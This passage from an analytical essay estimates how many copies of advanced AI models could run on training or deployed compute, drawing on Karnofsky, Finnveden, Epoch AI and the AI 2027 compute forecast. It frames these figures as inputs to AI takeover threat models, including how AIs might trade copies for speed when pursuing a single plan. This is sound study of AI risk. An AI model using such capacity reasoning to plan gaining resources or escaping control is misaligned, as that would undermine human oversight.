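The rule gives the total running time possible with as much compute as training used, but someone still has to provide that compute a second time. A reader of Karnofsky's essay raised this problem, asking him what would happen if training took 99% of the money. A developer that owns a supercomputer can use it to run the model once training ends, but one that rents servers may have spent its whole budget on training and have no money left to run it.

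Karnofsky replied that he mainly had in mind a developer with twice the resources needed for training. He accepted that the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he argued that investors who had funded the training while the project was still speculative would probably provide at least as much again to run copies once it had succeeded. If they didn't, computing would keep getting cheaper, and before long someone else would have twice the necessary resources.

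The reply is convincing about money. Rented chips also still exist when a lease ends, so the developer or a competitor can rent them again. The reader's example doesn't weaken Karnofsky's figure much, because a developer with only 1% of its budget left could still pay for about 3 million copy-years. The objection is stronger against the smaller estimates, since 1% of Finnveden's 500,000 copies is only 5,000.

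Developers have found money for both training and running models. Epoch AI cites a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training costs three times as much per token as running a model, so training on 10 trillion tokens costs as much as running a model for 30 trillion. By this rough comparison, OpenAI was spending about as much each year on running its models as on training them. Epoch AI argues that a developer should spend about equally on the two if it can get the same performance either by training more or by using more compute when the model runs.

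Even on hardware the developer already owns, the copies use electricity and take up chips that could do other work, such as training the next model. A developer in a close race might prefer to keep much of its cluster for training. It would use those chips for copies only if the copies were worth more to it than a better model a few months later. That seems likely if they can do the work of highly paid people, and less likely if they are only slightly useful.

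### Amodei's "millions of instances"

The "millions of instances" in Amodei's definition of powerful AI also run on the hardware that trained the model. His figure is much smaller than Karnofsky's, but his copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so one million of them would do as much as 10 to 100 million copies at human speed.

Amodei doesn't show how he arrived at the number, but Finnveden's formula can be used to estimate what it requires. If human speed means the pace of speech, a million copies at ten times that speed produce about 33 million tokens per second. A cluster that trained its model in a hundred days could match this if the training data came to nearly 100 trillion tokens, about ten times Epoch AI's figure for a typical modern model. For a hundred times human speed, the training data would have to be ten times larger again. The lower end of his range is therefore a fairly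 short step beyond existing practice, but the upper end needs much larger training runs or models that take much less compute to run.

His estimate isn't independent of the others, because it also assumes that the training cluster is reused to run copies. But it is based on machines he expected to exist by about 2027, rather than on a hypothetical training run of 10^30 FLOP.

### A fixed cost per copy, and expensive training

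All of these estimates treat the compute needed to run a copy as a fixed property of the model. Karnofsky assumes 10^14 FLOP/s whatever the copy is doing, and Finnveden assumes a set number of FLOP per token. But a token doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work, and inference scaling increases the number of tokens per task.

A later reviewer of Finnveden's post raised this point and thought it was no longer clear that extra compute would mean more mediocre thinkers. Finnveden answered that a very long chain of weak steps can still be "lots of mediocre thinking", even if it looks from outside like one clever system. That may be right about how the system works, but such long chains would still leave compute for fewer human-equivalent workers. A later section covers whether the first mildly superintelligent systems would need them.

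The estimates also assume that training takes far more compute than running one copy for a year. This holds for current methods because models need so much data, and Finnveden says his minimum applies only as long as they don't become much better at learning from less. If researchers found a method that learned as quickly as people do, 32 years of experience might be enough. If each of those years took three times as much compute in training as in running, the compute used for training could run about a hundred copies for a year. The limit on copies would then be the number of other chips in the world that could run the model, and how many of them the developer, its customers or the AI itself could get, rather than the size of the developer's own cluster.

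## How many copies could run on today's chips?

The copy-years rule depends on a guess about how much training human-level AI will need. Another method starts from existing chips. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how much human work OpenAI could do with the hardware it was using to run its models in autumn 2025. Their median estimate was 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, called it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

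### From chips to tokens

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or around 480,000, to run models for its users. The rest went to training and experiments.

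An H100 can in principle do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, 480,000 of them would do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. Chips running a language model do much less, largely because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch assumed they reach 5% to 30% of the maximum and settled on about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of the theoretical total.

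OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5. Epoch guessed that it has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily compute by the compute needed per token gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch checked this against usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggested about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software also calls GPT-5 directly, and Epoch added a quarter for this to reach 20 trillion. It then combined the two methods into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. (Sam Altman's figure of 100 billion a day, in the previous section, is an older claim from when OpenAI had far fewer users.)

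The two methods agree well, but the message length is a guess, and halving it would halve the result. Epoch also compared its median with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported for July 2025. This comparison is weaker support than it looks, because Google's figure may include the text its models read as well as the text they write. Epoch noted in a later article that a more recent Google total very likely includes both.

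### From tokens to workers

The exchange rates in the first section turn these tokens into workers. At the speed of human thought, or 240,000 tokens per working day, this gives

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought. Epoch's other rate avoids that assumption by using METR's software tasks, which put a day's work at 800,000 to 8 million tokens:

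19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers.

The METR rate has the advantage of coming from finished work, but it covers only software. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need to think it through, so Epoch didn't want to rely on either rate alone. Its combined figure of 7 million works out to about 2.7 million tokens for a day's work. The top of the confidence interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median is useful mainly as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

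Seven million copies would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. They would also be hundreds of times the workforce of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch estimated at roughly 10,000 people. The second comparison matters for Karnofsky's argument about growth, because AIs that improve AI would add to a research workforce that is still small.

However, the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do. Epoch's economic model, *GATE* (2025), separates the share of tasks that AI can perform from the amount of AI labour available for each of them. The figure of 7 million estimates only the amount of labour. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include work that GPT-5 can't do however many tokens it uses. The same limit applies to a takeover, where extra copies don't help if no copy can carry out an essential step of the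 plan.

Epoch derived this capacity from the chips that were already answering ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI would have had to stop serving those users to put all 7 million workers on its own project.

### Counting brains instead of tokens

Some earlier estimates of the number of digital workers divide the available compute by the compute of a human brain. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is a little over 10^20 FLOP/s. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, which was also Cotra's central estimate, OpenAI's compute is enough for about 100,000 brains.

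Epoch AI describes this as "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. The 500 figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since 500 times 100,000 is 50 million and the abstract of the essay by Denain and colleagues still refers to "tens of millions" of workers.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the working day. A simulated brain could work three eight-hour shifts a day, so 100,000 brains would do the work of at least 300,000 people. That reduces the gap to a factor of about 20. The rest is a real disagreement about how much compute the work takes. Epoch's figures imply that GPT-5 does a day's work with about a twentieth of the compute that a brain is thought to use in eight hours.

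GPT-5 may need so little compute because it does only part of what a brain does. If the remaining abilities require much larger models, the number of workers could fall towards the count based on estimates of the brain's compute. That count is also very uncertain. The same chips would run about a million copies at Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, or about 10,000 at the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for transformative AI.

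### How many instances of GPT-5 were running?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a third number in the online notes to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One note, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, estimates that on the order of 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. It doesn't explain how they arrived at this number.

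If an instance means one copy, the figure of 200,000 instances is hard to reconcile with Epoch's token estimate. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second, so each instance would have to write 1,100 tokens a second. At a more ordinary 50 tokens a second, the same output would take 4.4 million copies. Yudkowsky and Soares may have meant something closer to a server that holds the model and answers several users at once, or Epoch's estimate may be too high.

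Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on their number, because they doubt that an AI instance will ever be much like an individual person. They care more about timing. They expect a million copies to be running soon after AIs become capable enough that a million of them could take over, since a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it has. For a model the size of GPT-5, OpenAI had probably passed a million copies already. Whether the delay would be as short for a much more expensive model depends on how much hardware each copy needs.

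### Karnofsky's division with 2025 figures

Karnofsky divided 10^30 FLOP of training by 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. Estimates for real models can now replace both numbers. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For the cost of a worker, its figures for GPT-5 give 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, at 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Over 250 working days,

cheapest worker-year: 800,000 × 100 billion × 250 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

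most expensive worker-year: 8 million × 600 billion × 250 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The compute that trained Grok 4 is therefore enough for between 0.4 million and 25 million worker-years. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is 12 to 750 times as large. The training run he assumed was about 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's, but the number of workers falls by a smaller factor because each worker needs less compute than he allowed for a copy.

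This calculation is only an illustration. It combines one company's training run with another company's model, and Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. It also assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train one. They usually do less, which would lower the result. Using the exchange rate based on human thought would raise it to between 14 million and 83 million worker-years, still well short of 300 million.

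The chips used for a single training run in 2025, then, could not have run as many AI workers as Karnofsky described, even if those workers did only the limited set of tasks that GPT-5 can do, so a developer would have needed other chips as well.

### Who uses the world's AI chips?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, including rented chips. OpenAI had the most, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 386,000 a year earlier and 103,000 the year before that.

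The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch converted this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave nearly the same answer. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote about it for investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch had to judge how much of each parent company's computing power goes to frontier AI rather than to uses like choosing advertisements.

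Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

The last column of the table assumes that each developer uses half its chips to run workers, at about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. This rate comes from Epoch's estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between running models and research in 2025. Anthropic used more than half of its computing power for research and training, so its figure is somewhat too high.

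| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation | GPT-5-level workers on half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 7 million |
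| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 4 million |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% | 45 million |

The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest went to recommending posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers or running smaller companies' models. If every operating chip in the world had run GPT-5 instead, there would have been about 230 million workers, close to Karnofsky's several hundred million. His population was therefore nearly possible in 2025 for a model of GPT-5's size, but only by using everyone's chips at once.

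A developer can get access to more chips quickly, though. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which owns a competing laboratory. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which by the same conversion could run about 4 million GPT-5-level workers.

### Bringing the estimate up to late 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple over the year, and its May article suggests growth of around four times. That would give OpenAI 5 million to 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If OpenAI still uses half of them to run models, it would have five to seven times as many for that purpose as in the original estimate,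 and the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to roughly 40 to 50 million. Scaling the confidence interval in the same way gives a range from about 2 million to 2 billion.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is growing fast. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is increasing fourfold each year.

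Counting H100-equivalents may understate the growth, because they measure arithmetic and a copy also needs memory. Epoch's second index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once from AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. On this index, the capacity of all the AI chips ever sold grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The index assumes each agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about a thousand more, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Nvidia's recent GB300 chip can handle eight times as many of these requests at once as its older H200.

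If OpenAI's chips improved as much as the world's did, the number of workers on long tasks could nearly double, to between 70 and 90 million. But the index measures what the hardware should be able to do, and when Epoch tested a GB300 with a real model, Kimi K3, it got about half the predicted output. Epoch also expects the next generation of Nvidia chips to bring a gain of about 2.2 times instead of eight.

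The number of tokens that AI companies process is a poor basis for updating the estimate, because it includes text that a model has already processed and is reading again. Rereading takes little arithmetic, so counting those tokens as new thought would greatly overestimate the work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the seven-day average of token use had reached 7.3 trillion for agents by August 2026, against 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were reread text.

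The laboratories' computing power can't grow faster than the industry's forever. Epoch AI considers a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their supply each year, while the world's supply triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could add copies only as fast as the industry could make chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

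### Larger models and longer outputs

All of these updates are estimates of how many workers like GPT-5 a bigger stock of chips could run. A mildly superintelligent system would be much more capable than GPT-5 and would probably have more active parameters or use more tokens per task.

Developers already had reasons to build bigger models. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it had learned to use them well. Developers can use the extra compute to train on more data instead of adding parameters. If a model has twice as many active parameters, the same chips can run half as many workers.

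The number of copies also depends heavily on how much text each one has to keep in memory. Epoch AI modelled all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, running the open model Kimi K2.6. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the chips could run 400 million copies that each read a short document, but only 10 million that each work through a very long one. Tasks like planning an operation or running a research project seem closer to working through a very long document.

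Epoch has since made an estimate that takes memory into account from the start. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers will have shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. Rescaling from GPT-5 gives a higher figure than the frontier estimate even for an earlier date, about 700 million GPT-5-level workers by the end of 2026, if the world's operating chips triple that year as Epoch expects. Agents and workers are different units, since an agent can work all night, but even if each agent covered three human shifts, the frontier estimate would equal only 100 to 500 million workers.

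The effects of larger models and longer outputs multiply. If the first mildly superintelligent system has ten times as many active parameters as GPT-5, OpenAI's 40 to 50 million workers at the end of 2026 become 4 to 5 million. If it also writes ten times as many tokens to do a day's work, the number falls to 400,000 to 500,000. That would still be around 50 times the staff of all the leading laboratories in 2025, but only about as many people as one very large company employs. More efficient software would raise the number again, and a later section covers how quickly the cost of a given level of performance has been falling.

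## What does the same compute buy: more copies, more speed or more thought?

A fixed stock of chips running a given model produces a roughly fixed number of tokens per second. Whoever controls the chips can spread those tokens over many slow copies or give more of them to a few fast ones:

tokens per second = copies × tokens per second for each copy.

The amount of finished work also depends on how many tokens each result takes:

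results per second = copies × speed of each copy ÷ tokens per result.

OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025, or 220 million a second, would have been enough for 4.4 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. By the first section's measure of 240,000 tokens in eight hours, a person thinks at a little over 8 tokens a second, so each copy would think about six times as fast.

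Suppose every result takes ten times as many tokens because the model has to reason for longer to get the answer right. All 4.4 million copies still run, but they finish only as much work as 440,000 did before. Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that one could also describe this as the same number of copies working more slowly, with the same loss of work per day.

"Six times human speed" therefore measures how fast a copy writes, which may differ from how fast it gets things done. If a person's day of work takes GPT-5 between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, as METR's software tasks suggest, a copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 4.5 to 44 hours to do it.

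### What limits the speed of one copy?

A language model can read a long text quickly because it processes all the tokens in parallel. It writes much more slowly, since each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token it writes, the chips move the model's parameters from memory to the processors and then do the arithmetic.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how fast language models can write text on Nvidia's H100 chips. Llama 3 8B, for example, is a small model whose 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, so it needs nearly 5 milliseconds to read this model once. A single chip can therefore write about 200 tokens a second at most.

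Several chips can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time. But they have to combine their results several times in each layer, which takes longer with more chips. Erdil finds that Llama 3 8B runs fastest on 11 chips, where it writes 966 tokens a second. This is less than five times the speed of one chip, and adding more chips beyond 11 makes the model slower.

The table gives Erdil's maximum speeds for five models and compares them with the speed of human thought. The GPT-4 row relies on outside analysts' description of the model.

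| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Chips needed | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 | 11 | 116 |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-3 | 148 | 42 | 18 |
| PaLM-540B | 86 | 79 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 173 | 7 |

As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. If a mildly superintelligent system had ten times as many parameters as today's models, the same chips could run fewer copies of it, and each copy's top speed would be about a third as high.

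The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token, and Erdil's table assumes short texts and H100 chips. Newer methods can beat these speeds. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples a model's writing speed. Even so, present hardware is very far from Bostrom's example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which would have to write about 83,000 tokens a second.

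### Why slower copies are cheaper

AI companies usually run their models well below maximum speed because it is cheaper to serve many requests each time the chips read the parameters (batching).

Epoch AI's model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, mentioned in the first section, shows how much this saves. The rack can read the 500 gigabytes of parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds, so in theory a single request would get about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 requests of 8,000 tokens each, every request would still get about 770 tokens a second, for a total of about 670,000. Each copy would run a third slower, but the rack would produce 580 times as many tokens.

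Past that point the processors have no spare capacity. Doubling the number of requests then halves the speed of each one and doesn't increase total output.

Real racks are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its model to test results, it found that the chips achieved only about 30% of their stated memory speed. It also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds on each pass through the language model, which alone limits the speed to about 200 passes a second. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch found companies serving several leading models at roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second.

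Finnveden's figure of nearly 500,000 copies, which assumes 50 tokens a second for each, therefore still rests on a realistic speed.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known estimate of both the number of copies and their speed comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI improves so quickly that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Dean predicts in the summary that a leading company could then run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power.

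In an example of his method, a model with 10 trillion parameters runs on 1,000 specialised chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The parameters take up 5 terabytes. Each chip has room for the working text of 440 copies if it holds the whole model, making 440,000 copies in all. A chip has to read 16 terabytes of parameters and text to write one token for each of its copies, and it can do this 45 times a second.

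The same chips could run far fewer copies much faster. Dean spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and has it serve only ten requests at a time. That leaves 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output in this example falls by more than nine-tenths, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

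Dean's headline figures don't match his table for the last quarter of 2027. The table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second each, or 258 million tokens a second in total. A million copies at the summary's 500 words a second would produce about 670 million tokens a second.

The lower total is only slightly more than the 220 million tokens a second that OpenAI was probably producing in autumn 2025. Dean's forecast is dramatic because it assumes that a superintelligent system produces each token, not because of the number of tokens.

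Dean's hardware assumptions have been fairly accurate so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total had passed 15 million by early January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold each year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025.

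Dean also expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million during 2025, an average of about 1 million. If OpenAI reaches the 5 to 7 million projected in the previous section by the end of 2026, its average for the year will be close to 4 million.

There is less evidence on how companies will divide their computing power. Dean's best guess was that AI research assistants would use 4% of the leading company's computing power in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This is consistent with a growing share, but we can't tell from it how large the share is.

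The most important assumptions are still untested. Dean expects a leading company to design the specialised chip in 2027 with help from AI. Fast chips of a different kind already exist, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, which has nearly 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. But each WSE-3 holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many of them. Dean also assumes that AI researchers will manage to fit a superintelligent system into 2 trillion parameters, a fifth of the size of the model he expects in early 2027. Accurate predictions about the number of chips are not evidence for that assumption.

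### Why a million copies do less than a million times the work

Counting tokens implies that a million copies are a million times as useful as one. This is reasonable when each copy has a separate job, such as answering one customer, but it overstates how useful the copies are on a joint project, for three reasons.

Some steps depend on earlier ones. If 1% of a project has to be done in sequence, extra copies can't make the project more than 100 times faster, even if they do the other 99% instantly.

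Copies also duplicate one another's work. They share the same parameters, so they are likely to try many of the same ideas when they work on the same problem.

Finally, the copies have to coordinate. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, so each copy can't keep up with all the others. Managers and written summaries reduce the problem, but they also use tokens. AI systems have the advantage of reading very quickly. Finnveden suggests that an AI could split into ten copies, explore ten lines of thought, and then have each copy read all the results almost immediately. A later section covers how well AI agents have coordinated in practice.

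Shared resources can also run short. Dean allocates only 6% of the company's computing power in late 2027 to running AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. He thinks running more researchers would leave too little computing power to test their ideas.

A simple rule shows how much these losses could matter:

output = copies^0.5.

Under this rule, a million copies do as much work as a thousand copies would if none of their effort were lost. This result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which is assumed rather than measured.

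| Exponent | A million copies do the work of | Effect of running a hundredth as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | output falls to 1/100 |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | output falls to 1/40 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | output falls to 1/10 |
| 0.3 | 63 | output falls to 1/4 |

The losses weaken Karnofsky's argument from numbers, since several hundred million copies may be much less formidable than they sound. But they also weaken the objection that so many copies would cost too much to run. If the last ninety-nine copies in every hundred add little, being unable to afford them hurts the AIs' chances less.

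Losses from parallel work also make speed more valuable. A copy that runs twice as fast gets through a chain of dependent steps in half the time, unless it has to wait for something in the outside world. Applying the rule to Dean's 1,000 chips,

440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second: 45 × 440,000^0.5 ≈ 30,000

1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second: 1,350 × 1,000^0.5 ≈ 43,000.

The small, fast group gets more done with a fifteenth of the tokens. If the exponent were above about 0.56, the large, slow group would do better. AIs trying to earn money at millions of separate jobs would therefore do best with many copies, while AIs working on a single plan or a hard research problem might prefer a few thousand fast ones. A cluster's owner, or the AIs themselves, might therefore choose to run fewer copies than the cluster could support.

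### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Developers can also train a model more, so that it can often reach the right answer with less thought, or train it less and let it make up for that by thinking longer.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and compute used during play in the board game Hex. He trained many models with AlphaZero, a method in which a model learns to judge positions and also searches through possible moves before it plays. With ten times as much training compute, a model could play equally well using roughly a tenth as much compute during the game.

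Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result might not carry over to other tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several techniques, including written chains of reasoning and pruning, which removes parts of a trained model. They concluded that a developer could typically cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

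Language models that reason before answering seem to fit this range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, compares scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that better-trained models reached with 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs less compute per token.

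Ord notes that many techniques for using more inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which further thinking doesn't help. But developers have found ways to use more compute before reaching it. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

### "Train once, deploy many"

A developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI an advantage over human workers, because a developer can use extra compute both to run more copies and to make every copy better.

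Epoch's argument has two assumptions. With the same model, twice as much inference compute produces twice as much output. And a developer can exchange training for inference at a steady rate, so that a tenfold increase in training compute saves a factor of 10^c in inference compute. Together they give

output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c.

Epoch takes c to be about 1, as Jones found for Hex, but calls the value very uncertain. In its example, a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for training and another 10^26 for inference. Doubling inference compute alone doubles output because twice as many copies can run, and doubling training compute alone does the same because each copy needs half as much compute for the same work. Doubling both quadruples output with only twice the total compute.

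Epoch expects the exchange to work over only a few orders of magnitude, and it ignores the possibility that so much extra output might lower prices. Losses from parallel work also cast doubt on the first assumption. If output grew only with the square root of the effective number of copies, doubling both kinds of compute would double output instead of quadrupling it.

That difference matters for Karnofsky's scenario of an AI population that funds its own growth. Epoch describes a toy economy in which AIs make computer chips and use all of them to train and run more AI. Under Epoch's assumptions, growth keeps accelerating. Under the square-root rule with c equal to 1, growth would settle at a constant percentage rate, which could still be high.

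## Would the first such systems cost too much to run in large numbers?

Karnofsky's argument needs systems that are cheap to run, and several writers have given reasons to think that the first ones might not be.

### An early estimate from the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the cost argument before reasoning models existed. They estimated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 for about $25 an hour or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten things that would all have to happen and got 0.4%. They gave low running costs the lowest probability of the ten, 16%.

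Like Cotra, they started from the brain, but they thought her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s was far too low. In their view, a real neuron is about 1,000 times as complex as a unit in an artificial network. They also argued that a neuron does computation not only when it fires, about once a second, but every time it might fire, which could be 100 times a second. Together these changes raise the estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s.

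They assumed that an H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s and would cost $2.50 an hour to rent at scale. At the lower brain estimate, one human-equivalent AI would therefore cost

(10^20 ÷ 10^15) × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour.

The matching cell of their table, which uses rounder numbers, gives at least $300,000 an hour at 2023 prices. A single copy would need 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models in autumn 2025, which would have been enough for fewer than five copies.

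The cost depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain. At the same rental price, Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s for a transformative model costs $25 an hour, exactly the threshold Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set. Karnofsky's 10^14 costs 25 cents an hour. The earlier comparison between GPT-5 and the brain suggested that language models can do useful work with far less compute than this. The $300,000 figure is therefore mainly of historical interest, unless the abilities these models still lack turn out to be very expensive.

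Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply their argument only to threats that come from doing ordinary work in bulk, which is the kind Karnofsky describes. An AI that could wipe out humanity through one exceptional feat, such as designing a new kind of weapon, would only have to do so once, so the cost would hardly matter.

### The price of o3

The argument became more popular in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores 75%. At its most thorough setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

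Some people in AI safety inferred that the first human-level systems might cost roughly 1,000 times more to deploy than they had expected. Karnofsky's scenario would then be much less plausible, because there would be little deployment overhang. The developer would still own a huge cluster when training ended, but it couldn't immediately run hundreds of millions of copies on it. On this view, people should worry less about AIs that win through numbers or speed, and slightly more about a few very clever ones.

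A rough calculation shows how expensive o3 was. At $2.50 an hour, the $3,000 price of solving one puzzle would rent an H100 for 1,200 hours. If that price reflected only chip rental, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could have solved 400 puzzles an hour. About 67 people could have matched that rate if each needed ten minutes per puzzle.

A thousandfold increase would also shrink the earlier estimates. Finnveden's minimum of nearly 500,000 copies would fall to about 500. OpenAI's projected 40 to 50 million workers at the end of 2026 would fall to between 40,000 and 50,000. That is still several times the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories in 2025, but it is no longer comparable to a country.

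However, the factor of 1,000 is a guess based on one model's most expensive setting on one benchmark. That setting is a poor guide to normal use because the last few points of performance usually cost the most. Sam Altman said at the time that it would be strange to be able to buy "marginally more performance for exponentially more money". He also said o3-mini, a smaller version, would beat OpenAI's previous reasoning model on many coding tasks at a much lower cost.

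One objection to the argument from o3 is that running a huge number of copies is itself a form of inference scaling. A developer can use the same compute to run one system for a long time or many systems briefly, so perhaps the new models don't change Karnofsky's picture very much.

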